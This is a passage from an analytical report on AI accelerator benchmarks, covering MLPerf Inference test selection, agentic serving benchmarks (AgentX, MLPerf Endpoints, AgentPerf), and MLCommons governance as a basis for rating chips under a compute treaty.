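The invented chips A (1,000 TFLOP/s and 3 terabytes per second) and B (300 TFLOP/s and 4 terabytes per second) illustrate this when they run a 70-billion-parameter model, whose 16-bit weights take up 140 gigabytes. If the weights fit in either chip's memory and the KV cache is ignored, chip A takes 47 milliseconds to read the weights and chip B takes 35. Under a limit of 200 milliseconds per token, both can run batches large enough to reach their peak compute rates, so A produces about 7,100 tokens per second and B about 2,100. Under a limit of 40 milliseconds,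 B still produces about 2,100, but A fails because it cannot read the weights in time. Two A chips could pass by splitting the model and reading half the weights each, provided the link between them was fast enough, so under a tight limit the rating can depend on link speed as well as memory bandwidth.

Real chips have changed places in this way. AMD compared its MI355X with two Nvidia GPUs on Llama 2 70B in v6.0, using servers with eight chips each. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) gives these figures:

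| Scenario | MI355X speed relative to B200 | MI355X speed relative to B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 100% | 92% |
| Server | 97% | 93% |
| Interactive | 119% | 104% |

The B300 leads in the offline scenario but trails in the interactive one, even though both use the same model and questions. A cap equivalent to 100,000 B300s would allow 108,700 MI355Xs if based on the offline result, but only 96,200 if based on the interactive one. All three chips have about the same specified memory bandwidth, so software probably explains part of the reversal.

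### From BERT to Llama 3.1 405B

BERT entered MLPerf Inference in v0.7, in 2020. It reads a passage in one pass and marks the words that answer a question. It generates no text, so the test had no decode phase. A copy of MLPerf's official test list on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, shows BERT among the data-centre tests until v4.1 in 2024. From v5.0 it was used only to test edge systems, which are small machines outside data centres.

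Early in 2023, MLCommons set up a task force on large language models. It planned a small test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and a large one on GPT-3, but postponed the large test because of technical problems. GPT-J joined the suite in v3.1 that year, and 11 organisations submitted results. The model summarised news articles, reading about ten tokens for each one it wrote. Decode now affected the results, but the test measured it crudely, recording only when the last token came out. In v5.1 (September 2025), MLCommons replaced GPT-J with Llama 3.1 8B, kept the same articles, and added time limits for the first token and for each later one. It wanted a popular model that needed little enough compute to give chip makers an easy way into the suite.

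For v4.0 (March 2024), a new task force chose Llama 2 70B over GPT-3, two Falcon models and BLOOMZ. Every submitter needed a licence to use the model, which narrowed the choice, and Meta agreed to let MLCommons distribute Llama 2 to its members. Llama 2 was also easier to run than GPT-3, wrote good answers, and attracted the most community interest, which the task force judged by contributions and leaderboards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Chips running Llama 2 70B had to fetch nearly twelve times as many weights per step as with GPT-J and generate about four times as many tokens per request.

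The task force took 24,576 questions from OpenOrca, a public collection of questions and answers, and capped each question and each answer at 1,024 tokens. The test therefore used at most half of Llama 2's 4,096-token context window. The task force also considered conversations in which context builds up from turn to turn. The accuracy and speed of a dialogue were hard to measure, so the task force rejected these conversations, which kept the KV cache small.

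MLPerf Inference added Mixtral 8×7B in August 2024. MLCommons' *New MLPerf Inference v4.1 Benchmark Results Highlight Rapid Hardware and Software Innovations* (2024) presents it as the suite's first mixture-of-experts test. The test added maths and programming problems to the OpenOrca questions. For the first time, memory had to hold several times as many weights as the chip used for any one token.

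Version 5.0 then added Llama 3.1 405B. Miro Hodak, a co-chair of the inference group, acknowledged that the test was harder and slower to run, but argued that organisations were trying to deploy models of this size (release quoted in AIwire, 2025). The task force chose the model for its popularity and its context window of 128,000 tokens. It assembled long documents from four public datasets, with tasks that include summarising government reports and finding facts in irrelevant text.

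The test's inputs average 9,400 tokens, about 7% of the context the model can take. Based on the model's published dimensions, a 16-bit KV cache takes about 5 gigabytes per user at that length and 66 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. A server short of memory could therefore do well on this test but badly on documents that fill the context. The longer inputs mainly added prefill, because the model processes almost 14 input tokens for each token it generates.

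### Reasoning turns the load around

In v5.1, MLCommons added the suite's first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. The task force chose it because they wanted to time long outputs, and the model was fully open, under a permissive licence, and competitive with commercial models at its release. The questions come from five public datasets of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, chosen because they are hard enough to need long reasoning. Answers may run to 20,000 tokens and average 3,880, almost five times the questions' average of 800.

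A rough calculation shows how differently the two large models load the same chip. In v6.0, NVIDIA reports offline results on its GB300 system of 271 tokens per second per GPU for Llama 3.1 405B and 9,821 for DeepSeek-R1, counting only tokens written. Each token, read or written, takes about two operations per active parameter. Llama uses all 405 billion parameters and processes 14.8 tokens for each one it writes, or about 12 trillion operations per written token. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters and processes 1.2 tokens for each one it writes, or about 0.09 trillion operations. Leaving out attention, each GPU performed about 3,250 trillion operations per second on Llama and 880 trillion on DeepSeek-R1. It did almost four times as much arithmetic per second on Llama because that test consists mostly of reading. A chip with lower peak performance but the same memory would probably slow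 down much more on Llama than on DeepSeek-R1.

In v6.0 MLCommons added an interactive scenario for DeepSeek-R1 that cut the limit per token from 80 milliseconds to 15, raising the minimum rate from 12.5 tokens per second to 67. The model's weights take up 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form. If a batch is large enough to use every expert, eight chips with 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth each need about 10 milliseconds to read all the weights, two-thirds of the time allowed. With 72 such chips, reading them takes just over 1 millisecond. Nvidia sells racks in which 72 GPUs share fast links, and it lists splitting experts across many GPUs as one of the methods behind its result.

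Submitters could also use speculative decoding, in which a small add-on guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks them in one pass. With three guesses, a user can gain up to four tokens each time the weights are read, so the method uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. A vendor could cheat by training the add-on on questions like those in the test, making its guesses unusually good. MLCommons therefore required everyone to use the add-on that DeepSeek had published, without further training. In its first standard for the method, it also banned storing the add-on's weights in fewer bits.

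The other new language test in v6.0 was GPT-OSS 120B, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. It has 117 billion parameters, of which it uses 5.1 billion per token. The task force chose it because it is a popular and capable open model whose reasoning effort users can set to low, medium or high. For the first time in MLPerf Inference, the task force used separate datasets for accuracy and speed. Submitters prove accuracy on hard mathematics, science and programming problems at high effort, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer. They measure speed while the model summarizes medical articles at low effort.

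MLCommons says it uses separate datasets for speed and accuracy because real services handle both routine requests and hard problems, and because this makes it easier to pick the best dataset for each purpose. But the speed score covers only the routine requests. In the timed test, GPT-OSS 120B processes four input tokens for each token it generates, so this test of a reasoning model shifts the emphasis back towards prefill. A chip could slow down badly during long reasoning without losing speed points. Separate datasets also allow a system to sacrifice accuracy in one mode but not the other, so MLCommons added two checks. One measures accuracy on the science questions with the system running as it does in the timed test. The other requires the average length of the timed answers to stay within 10% of the reference.

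### Pictures, video, retrieval and agents

Five of the eleven datacenter tests in v6.0 were new or had a new scenario. taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* quotes one person who called this the most significant revision so far. Besides the two language additions, MLCommons replaced its recommendation test with DLRMv3, which uses the transformer design common in language models and needs more computation. It also added tests for images combined with text and for video. The image test runs Alibaba's Qwen3-VL on data from the online shopping company Shopify, which had an engineer on the task force (Kanter, 2026, *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*). A company that serves such a model can supply realistic requests, but they represent its own business better than other companies' businesses.

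The video test runs Wan 2.2, another open model from Alibaba, which generates a clip from a written description. Nvidia's best result for a single request was 21 seconds, and its best offline result was 0.059 clips per second, or 17 seconds per clip. If both came from the same system, batching cut the time per clip by only about a fifth, whereas in decode it can multiply throughput many times over. A single video request apparently keeps the arithmetic units nearly fully busy. Adding video to a combined rating would therefore favour chips with high peak performance, the opposite of the effect of adding DeepSeek-R1.

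The v6.1 round of 16 September 2026 moved from single models to whole applications. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) describes a test of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. One model turns the question into a list of numbers, a search program finds passages with similar numbers in a database, another model ranks them, and one or more language models write the answer. The official version uses five models. Small models and database searches put a very different load on a system than a 671-billion-parameter model does, and some of that work may run on the server's ordinary processor. The result is closer to what a customer experiences, but it is a weaker measure of the accelerator alone.

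The other new test runs a coding agent on an edge machine and measures accuracy and speed separately. It brought agents into MLPerf Inference, though on small hardware. A treaty would mainly concern data centres, where the scarce resource is memory for many long sessions at once. A test on a single small machine gives little information about that.

### Who ran the new tests

Reddi and colleagues let submitters choose which tests to run. SPEC CPU, the standard suite for ordinary processors, requires results on every component, which makes sense for a processor that has to run any program. AI chips are often specialised, and a maker of camera chips has no reason to run a translation test. MLPerf's rule lets many companies take part, but it also lets a vendor skip a test that would make its chips look bad.

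In v6.0, Nvidia's platform was the only one with results on all the new models and scenarios. AMD submitted nothing on DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-VL, and entered the video test only in the open division, where results are not directly comparable. Intel entered workstation GPUs and ordinary processors. Google took part, but not with its latest TPU, and Cerebras, which specialises in fast inference, submitted nothing. Kanter reported "robust participation" in the interactive DeepSeek-R1 scenario, while Nvidia reported that its platform was the only one in that scenario. Both can be right, because 14 partners submitted results on Nvidia hardware in that round, but such results can't be used to compare Nvidia's chips with those of other makers.

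AMD first submitted results for DeepSeek-R1 a year after the model joined the suite. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 AMD MI355Xs took first place in both the offline and server scenarios. Nvidia's largest systems in that comparison had 288 GPUs. AMD's cluster had 78% more chips, so a lead of up to 78% in total throughput would not show that each chip was faster.

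Results are also less reliable when few teams enter a test. Red Hat, a software company, submitted a result for Nvidia's B200 on the new Qwen3-VL server test that beat the best entry for the newer B300 by 50%. If the systems had equal numbers of chips, a treaty using those results would have counted one B200 as 1.5 B300s. The most likely explanation is that Red Hat had better software for a model that few teams had worked on yet. With many competent entrants, somebody would probably have found the same improvements for the B300. Scores can agree closely when more teams take part. Nine partners submitted results on AMD's hardware, and their scores came within 4% of AMD's own.

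Llama 2 70B is one of the oldest tests and has the most submitters. It drew 24 of the 27 submitters in v5.1, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results*, and Kanter still called it the most popular test in v6.0, when the model was two years and eight months old. The test uses short questions and short answers, and the model uses every parameter for every token, so the workload differs from those of newer models in most of the ways that matter for a rating. For now, the tests that better match current work have results for fewer chips. A treaty could avoid this problem by requiring results on every test for every chip it counts, which a voluntary consortium cannot do.

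### Eight months from release to result

The table compares the month developers published each model with the month of its first MLPerf Inference results. The result dates for the Llama and Mixtral models come from MLCommons' announcements, including the v4.0 announcement on Business Wire and the v5.0 announcement (MLCommons, 2025).

| Model | Release | First results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | June 2021 | September 2023 | 27 months |
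| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | March 2024 | 8 months |
| Mixtral 8×7B | December 2023 | August 2024 | 8 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | April 2025 | 9 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 8 months |
| GPT-OSS 120B | August 2025 | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | April 2026 | 7 months |

The eight-month figure recurs largely because MLCommons publishes results only about every six months. In v4.0, v4.1 and v5.0, submissions were due 33 days before publication. DeepSeek-R1 came out less than six weeks before the v5.0 deadline, and Llama 3.1 405B came out three days before the v4.1 deadline. Both were in the suite one round later. Mixtral came out ten weeks before a deadline and was not included in that round, but Qwen3-VL came out about five months before one and was included. Preparing a test therefore seems to take between ten weeks and five months,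 and the rest of the eight months is the wait for the next round.

Much of the eight-month delay is spent on useful work, although that is a long time when models change this fast. The task force has to write and check a reference implementation, and submitters then rewrite it for their own chips. If the rules kept changing until the last week, the companies with the most engineers would gain most, and results produced under different versions could not be compared. After the deadline, submitters have only a few weeks to review each other's results. For Llama 2 70B, MLCommons gave everyone an extra week.

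Reddi and colleagues also chose mature models because the industry already knew how to run them efficiently. Results for less mature models can quickly become outdated. Six months after the first DeepSeek-R1 results, better software alone had made the same Nvidia system up to 2.7 times as fast on that model. Earlier results would have depended even more on the state of each vendor's software. For a treaty, a late but stable rating may be better than a prompt one that soon proves wrong by a factor of two or more, especially if the new model places similar demands on chips to the old one.

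This defence covers the months between choosing a model and publishing results, but not the years in which a whole kind of work has no test. ChatGPT made long conversations common from late 2022, but the task force for Llama 2 considered and rejected testing them. In v6.0, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, every datacenter language test still consisted of separate requests. The 2019 rules also banned caching, because hit rates vary between applications and the small datasets would have fitted entirely in a cache. Conversations and agents depend on reusing text that the system has already processed, so a test that made chips process it all again would greatly exaggerate prefill. MLCommons has since conceded, in its description of *MLPerf Endpoints*, that MLPerf needs more "velocity". Endpoints is a separate benchmark, on which NVIDIA (2026) published results in November 2026, and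 it includes agents whose conversation history grows with every turn.

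## Agentic serving benchmarks that are updated continuously

In 2026, three organisations launched benchmarks for AI agents, with results published at any time instead of in half-yearly rounds. SemiAnalysis runs AgentX as part of the InferenceX suite. MLCommons runs MLPerf Endpoints. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, runs AgentPerf. All three benchmarks replay recorded agent sessions and measure how well a system serves them.

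### Why fixed-length tests misdescribe agents

A typical older test sends independent requests, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* still recommends such tests for controlled comparisons because they are easy to repeat. But an agent's context grows with each call, and the agent waits for tools between calls. It may also start subagents, which work on parts of the task in parallel. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, the median request had 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens.

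*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts the KV cache hit rate above 95%, so a request of median length contains only about 7,100 new tokens, which happens to be close to the 8,000 in the older test. The older test therefore requires about the right amount of prefill, but the context it makes a chip hold in memory is about 16 times too short. Lengthening its input to 142,000 tokens would correct the context length, but without cache reuse the chip would do 20 times too much prefill. That would favour chips with high peak performance, such as the invented chip A.

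While an agent waits for a tool, its cache takes up the chip's memory unless the operator moves it to the server's ordinary memory or deletes it and recomputes it later. A chip with more memory can keep more paused sessions ready, an advantage that tests with independent requests don't measure.

The table compares the three benchmarks. Most of the details come from SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, Xu's *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark* (2026), and Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*.

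| | AgentX | MLPerf Endpoints (agentic tests) | AgentPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | August 2026 | Demonstration in March 2026, agentic tests in July, v1.0 in November | June 2026 |
| Traces | 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | More than 900 coding and business sessions | Coding sessions by three open models |
| Input tokens per request | Median 142,000, up to 1 million | Up to 262,000 in July | Mean 27,000, up to 131,000 |
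| Models include | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K3, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |
| Main measure | Output per chip or per megawatt, against speed per user | Total output, against speed per user | Input plus output per megawatt, against speed per request |
| Updates | SemiAnalysis reruns tests continuously | Companies submit at any time | Artificial Analysis adds and retests systems at any time |
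| Accuracy checks | Separate check for every result | Checks during the timed run and a separate coding test | Artificial Analysis verifies accuracy |

### InferenceX and AgentX

By February 2026, InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX, was running continuous tests on hundreds of chips (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026, *InferenceX v2*). With the addition of AgentX in August, it grew to more than 1,000 chips drawing about 2 megawatts. It still includes the fixed-length tests, but NVIDIA reports that SemiAnalysis has moved them to "maintenance mode".

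SemiAnalysis recorded Claude Code sessions from users who had opted in, then removed the prompts, code and tool results. It cut each input into blocks of 64 tokens and replaced each block with a hash computed from that block and everything before it. For the replay, a program fills the blocks with made-up code, using the same text wherever the hashes match, so a system can reuse its cache wherever reuse was possible in the original session. The replay also reproduces the recorded pauses and the order in which subagents start and finish.

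Each simulated agent starts 25–75% of the way through a session and completes ten more requests before timing begins, because an empty cache would distort the result. SemiAnalysis then measures for one hour and repeats the test with different numbers of agents. An agent sends its next request only after the earlier work it depends on is finished. A faster system therefore gets further through its sessions, so two systems may receive slightly different requests during the hour.

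The made-up code may be easier or harder for speculative decoding to guess than real code, so SemiAnalysis sets the number of accepted guesses to a value measured on real coding tasks. The made-up text could also send tokens to a model's experts in unusual proportions, as happened when MLPerf Training first tested DeepSeek-V3. The replay also can't show whether an answer is good, because the questions no longer mean anything. Quilici and colleagues report a separate accuracy check for every published point.

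The recordings are of real sessions, but they cover only one product, Claude Code, and one kind of work. SemiAnalysis kept only sessions with at least 20 requests, so the contexts are probably longer than in Claude Code use overall. The answer lengths also come from Anthropic's models, and the models used in the test might write longer or shorter answers.

Quilici and colleagues say SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million on the dataset before releasing it for free. They name Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI among InferenceX's supporters, and AMD and Nvidia engineers among the contributors to AgentX.

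Quilici and colleagues also count more than 70 changes to widely used serving software that engineers made using AgentX to measure performance. The benchmark's web page gives a figure of more than 50. They argue that most of these changes also speed up real traffic. SemiAnalysis mainly tests public versions of the software with published settings, so customers can run what the benchmark runs. This shows that customers can get the improvements, but not how much they gain. A company whose agents work with short contexts may gain little. The best evidence would be the speed of a company's own traffic before and after the changes.

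AgentX's recorded traffic is public, so vendors can tune for it as they can for any published test. NVIDIA's further claim that differences between systems on AgentX do not come from tuning for the benchmark therefore does not follow from every system receiving the same traffic.

### MLPerf Endpoints

The March demonstration of MLPerf Endpoints included results from AMD, Google, Intel, Krai and Nvidia, some of them on models already used in MLPerf Inference. The test program sends requests over a network to any address that serves a model, so it can time a rented cloud service as well as a server in a laboratory.

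MLCommons added the agentic tests in July. Nvidia supplied the coding sessions, and Workato, which sells software for automating business processes, supplied the rest. Workato used realistic workflows but simulated the customers' data. Xu, a researcher at Workato, explains that the company's sessions begin with a very large set of tool descriptions and business rules and often finish after relatively few turns. Thousands of conversations share the same opening text, so the result depends heavily on how well a system reuses it. In the coding sessions, the main problem is that the context keeps growing. Nvidia reports that the median context across the longer sessions of both kinds rises from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

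Unlike AgentX, Endpoints uses meaningful text, so it can check answers during the timed run. It compares the model's tool calls and its reading of the user's intent with reference values. A separate test, SWE-bench Verified, measures whether the model can still solve real software problems. Xu says that the checks prevent a system from winning by cutting its answers short.

Rolling submission is the main change from earlier MLPerf benchmarks. MLCommons considered a six-month cycle too slow when major models appear every few weeks. Companies can now submit results whenever they like and add more later. Kanter (2026), in *MLPerf Endpoints Session at GTC on March 19th at noon*, suggested product launches and conferences as good times to submit. MLCommons kept peer review and audits, but companies can publicise provisional results before review ends.

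Each result is a curve rather than a single number. Submitters run the test with different numbers of simultaneous requests and record the total throughput and the interactivity, which is the tokens per second each user receives. MLCommons plots the measured points as steps instead of joining them with a sloping line. For example, a system might produce 2,000 tokens per second in total when each user gets 100, and 10,000 when each user gets 20. A straight line between these points would imply a total of 6,000 when each user gets 60, but the system may never reach that total if the cache fills the memory somewhere in between. The step plot shows only 2,000, the best measured total at which each user gets at least 60.

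This caution is useful for a buyer, but a state trying to keep its chips' ratings low under a treaty could exploit it. If the system in the example could produce 3,500 tokens per second at 60 per user, leaving out that measurement would cut its rating by 43%. A treaty would therefore have to prescribe which points to measure. AgentPerf already uses a fixed set of concurrency levels (numbers of agents working at once).

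### AgentPerf

Artificial Analysis made its traces by having DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5 fix problems in public code repositories. The models worked through OpenCode, a program that lets a model read files, edit code and run tools. When the benchmark replays the traces, each simulated agent pauses after a tool call, typically for about a second and never for more than five seconds.

AgentPerf and AgentX are both meant to represent coding agents, but the mean input is 27,000 tokens in AgentPerf and the median is 142,000 in AgentX. Part of the difference probably arises because Artificial Analysis shortened AgentPerf's sessions to fit the models' recommended context, while SemiAnalysis removed sessions with few requests from AgentX. If a treaty specified its workload only as "a coding agent", the memory needed per session could vary by a factor of about five.

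Artificial Analysis keeps the full test set secret and gives vendors 500 sessions for tuning. At launch, it said it had based its targets on the speeds of commercial services and developed its method over a year with chip makers, inference providers and customers. It does not name a funder in the launch announcement or on the method page.

For Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), Nvidia supplied the settings for the B300 and GB300, while Artificial Analysis wrote its own for the H200 and AMD's MI355X. It warned that the H200 and MI355X might have more room for improvement because no vendor team had tuned them. The first comparison between Nvidia and AMD therefore compared Nvidia's tuning with an outside firm's, as well as the chips themselves.

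The main measure in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* changed within five months. In June, it was the number of agents a system could serve per megawatt while meeting fixed limits on output speed and time to first token. By November, the dashboard showed total throughput per megawatt against output speed. This total includes cached input. The mean input is 27,000 tokens and the median output is about 150, so output probably makes up only a few per cent of the total. The ratio between two chips may change little, because both replay the same sessions, but the raw figures aren't comparable with AgentX's output per megawatt.

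The two benchmarks also count megawatts differently. For AgentPerf, Artificial Analysis measures the power that the accelerator and its memory draw during the test, excluding ordinary processors, networks and cooling. Nvidia describes AgentX's figures as throughput per provisioned megawatt (power set aside for the system). A chip that needs a powerful host processor would therefore look better on AgentPerf.

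### Vera Rubin against GB300

On the seven tests in MLPerf Training v6.1, a GPU in Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as a GB300. On the Kimi K3 agentic test in Endpoints v1.0, Nvidia reports more than 10 times the throughput per kilowatt. In that test, both systems had to deliver an average of at least 50 tokens per second to each user, counting the wait for the first token. The last two rows of the table follow from the published figures above them.

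| Kimi K3 agentic test | Vera Rubin | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 | 0.67 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 | 21.3 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 | 0.90 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414.2 | 2,210.4 | 18.7 |
| Power (kW) | 100.89 | 60 | 1.68 |
| Tokens per second per kW | 410.5 | 36.8 | 11.1 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 1,294 | 46 | 28.1 |

The calculation confirms Nvidia's claim. The difference in units does not explain why the agentic gain is so much larger than the training gain, because the agentic gain is still about 28-fold per GPU, the unit of the training comparison. Under a cap equivalent to 100,000 GB300s, a state could have only about 3,600 Vera Rubin GPUs by this test, but at least 50,000 by any of the training tests. MLCommons has not verified the per-GPU figure. CoreWeave marks its own similar figure from Endpoints v0.7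 as unverified because it comes from dividing the verified total by the number of GPUs.

The minimum speed probably accounts for much of the gap. At the speeds shown, the GB300 system handled one request per GPU and Vera Rubin handled 32. The GB300s gained little from batching so few requests, so a lower minimum speed might narrow the gap considerably. The choice of measured points also matters a little, because the GB300 result exceeds the minimum by 12% and that system could perhaps have served a few more users at exactly 50 tokens per second.

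The power figures, which work out to 3.15 kilowatts per GPU for Vera Rubin and 1.25 for GB300, are also doubtful. If they applied to training, Vera Rubin would do only 0.56 to 0.79 times as much training per watt as GB300. It seems unlikely that a new generation would be less efficient, so the two figures may cover different equipment or come from different kinds of measurement. Nvidia calls them "provisioned power" in the text of its article and "operating power" in the footnote.

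MLCommons had verified the GB300 result, but the Vera Rubin result was still provisional when Nvidia announced it. The GB300 result's label begins with 1.0.0, and the Vera Rubin result's begins with 1.0.1. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to compare results from different versions only if MLCommons has declared those versions compatible, and require them to state any difference in version or verification.

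Differences in software maturity may be widening or narrowing the gap. If engineers tuned Kimi K3 more carefully for Vera Rubin than for GB300, later GB300 results will narrow the gap. But Vera Rubin is the newer system and may have more to gain from further tuning. In July, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found that Vera Rubin delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the older GB200 on DeepSeek-R1, and they expected the lead to grow as its software matured.

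NVIDIA's own AgentX measurements show an even larger gap. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. That speed is a much stricter requirement than 50, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result.

Agentic tests can show a larger or smaller advantage for the newer system than fixed-length tests do, depending on the model. By NVIDIA's figures, the GB300's advantage over the older H200 in throughput per megawatt is up to 40-fold on the fixed-length test with DeepSeek-R1. On AgentX, it is up to 15-fold with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 80-fold with Kimi K3. Memory capacity may explain the Kimi K3 figure. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, so it does not fit on one server with eight H200s, which has about 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory. If a treaty rated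 accelerators by throughput per megawatt relative to the GB300, the H200's rating with Kimi K3 as the reference model would be about a fifth of its rating with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Current results and fixed limits

Continuous updating has kept these benchmarks close to current models. The agentic tests in Endpoints started in July with Kimi K2.6, and by November Nvidia had results on Kimi K3. A new model usually takes about eight months to reach MLPerf Inference. Frequent retesting also captures improvements in software. Artificial Analysis saw settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily after the model's release.

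Continuous updating makes results from different months hard to compare. A live leaderboard may show one chip tested with software from March next to another tested with software from November. Comparisons across fixed rounds have the same problem, but all submitters within a round face the same deadline.

Under a treaty, whether the reference chip is retested after a software update could decide whether a state is complying. Suppose a state owns 100,000 chips, each rated equal to the reference chip, under a cap of 100,000. A software update then makes its chips 30% faster on the benchmark. If only the state's chips are retested, the fleet counts as 130,000 and the state is in breach without having bought any more chips. If the update speeds up the reference chip equally and both are retested, the rating does not change.

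A legal limit would therefore have to name a date and a version of the workload, along with the model, the software and the minimum speed per user. AgentX is well suited to this because it fixes the random choices in each replay and keeps numbered versions of the values it uses for speculative decoding. A limit written in June in AgentPerf's agents per megawatt, without a date or version, would have relied on a figure that was no longer the benchmark's main measure by November.

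Freezing a version would keep ratings comparable, but the workload would start to become outdated immediately. When AgentX launched, Quilici and colleagues warned that agent workloads were changing fast, and they planned the first update for three to four weeks later.

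## Who chooses the tests: MLCommons and China's standards bodies

SemiAnalysis can revise AgentX whenever it wants, but a new MLPerf test has to pass through MLCommons, a consortium of more than 125 members. Chip makers there lead task forces, write reference code and vote on disputed results. Huawei and several other Chinese chip makers take no part in MLCommons's work, and China's standards committee is preparing its own tests.

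### How a test gets into MLPerf

The process starts when members propose kinds of work to add or drop. MLPerf's submission rules, in a version from around 2024, set this timetable for training tests:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 weeks before submission | The working group decides how many tests it can handle |
| 26 weeks | Members choose which kinds of work to add or drop |
| 24 weeks | One person takes charge, task forces draft proposals, and an advisory board forms |
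| 20 weeks | The advisory board approves the test, and the model can no longer change |
| 16 weeks | The reference code is complete, and only bug fixes may follow |
| 12 weeks | Reference runs, which show how fast the model should learn, are due |
| 4 weeks | The code is final |
| Submission | Companies hand in their results |
| 1 to 3 weeks after | Submitters review each other's results |
| 4 weeks after | MLCommons publishes everything at once |

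The full cycle takes about 32 weeks, so work on each round has to begin before the previous one ends. Inference tests are fixed later, the model 14 weeks before submission and the code 9 weeks before. The switch from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B took eleven months, about 50% longer than the timetable allows.

A working group may add at most two tests per round and should aim for one or none. The training group has added two in each of the last three rounds. The inference group added four new models in v6.0, so by then it had either changed the limit or set it aside.

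The advisory board gives outsiders their best chance to influence a test. It can approve a proposal, reject it or ask for changes, and working groups are supposed to fill it with people who do not submit results. Carole-Jean Wu, a researcher at Facebook, chaired the board for recommendation tests, which gave Facebook, a large operator of recommendation systems, a say in how to measure them. But a working group may skip the board and rely on its own consensus. Even a test the board approves still needs the working group's acceptance, by consensus or, failing that, by a vote.

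### Consensus, votes and peer review

Submitters try to settle disputes over results by "grudging consensus". The rules do not define the phrase, but MLCommons preferred it to "51/49 votes" in the slides that announced its founding, so it probably means an outcome the losing side can live with. If the submitters can't reach consensus, each organisation with results in that round casts one vote. A simple majority decides between two options. With three or more, the committee uses a Condorcet method, which compares the options in pairs. A chair who has not submitted results breaks a tie, or a random number generator does if no such chair is available.

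Companies may vote on objections to their own results. The stated justification is a "balance of interests", since their competitors sit on the same committee. Submitters can also vote by a two-thirds majority to depart from the rules or exclude a submission, for instance one they consider deceptive. With 24 submitters, as in Training v6.0, that takes 16 votes.

Nvidia and AMD have one vote each, but so do the companies that build or rent out systems with their chips, because the rules deny a separate vote only to parents, subsidiaries and affiliates. *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Training v5.1 Submission*, by Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2025), lists nine partners with results on AMD hardware. Together with AMD, they made up half of the 20 submitters in that round. They can't be relied on to vote together, because several, such as Dell and Supermicro, also sell Nvidia systems.

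Each submitter must review at least one other submission. The organisers rank submitters by their number of results and pair those next to each other in the ranking, so the two with the most results review each other. Anyone who objects must cite the lines of code and the rule they break. If the committee upholds the objection, the submitter must fix the code, move the result to the open division or withdraw it. The committee may waive violations that change performance by less than 2%. After publication, any MLCommons member can still object, and a panel of at least four chairs can then appoint an investigator who has no conflict of interest.

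Rivals make good reviewers because they understand the tricks and gain from exposing them. However, their objections, votes and decisions stay confidential, and MLCommons deletes the private record once the next round is public. Outsiders can inspect the code of published results, but they can't find out which objections the committee rejected or why, so a government that relied on these ratings would have to trust the committee. Decisions also set no precedent unless MLCommons later writes them into the rules.

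Peer review also can't settle whether the rules allow something unrealistic. In Training v5.1, Nvidia submitted only results that used 4-bit arithmetic. Arunachalam and colleagues, who work at AMD, objected that 4-bit training was not ready for production and often had to switch back to 8-bit midway. They compared AMD's 8-bit results with those that other companies had obtained in 8-bit on Nvidia's B200 and B300, and found differences of only 3–6%, though AMD had an obvious interest in that comparison. Peer reviewers can't tell from a submitter's code whether laboratories really train in 4-bit.

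### Who may join

MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists a fee of $90,000 a year, plus $90,000 to join, for companies with at least 500 employees. Smaller companies pay $18,000 a year and $18,000 to join, and academics join free. All of these members can vote. Government bodies and non-profits can join only as non-voting observers and pay the same fees by size, so a ministry with at least 500 employees would pay $180,000 in its first year.

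Members have a vote, but only a round's submitters can vote on its disputed results. A bank or hospital that buys AI servers would have to submit its own results to get that second vote. Large cloud companies also buy AI servers, and Azure, Oracle and CoreWeave could vote on disputed results in Training v6.0 because they all submitted to it. These buyers operate large fleets, and their needs may differ from those of a company with a few servers.

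Chip makers also hold many of the leading positions. MLCommons lists Shriya Rishab of Nvidia and an engineer from Meta as chairs of the training group. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* lists Miro Hodak of AMD and Frank Han of Dell as chairs of the inference group. MLCommons' list of directors, which seems to date from 2022 or soon after, includes ten people. At least six came from companies that design AI chips (Alibaba, Google, Graphcore, Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm), and none came from a government.

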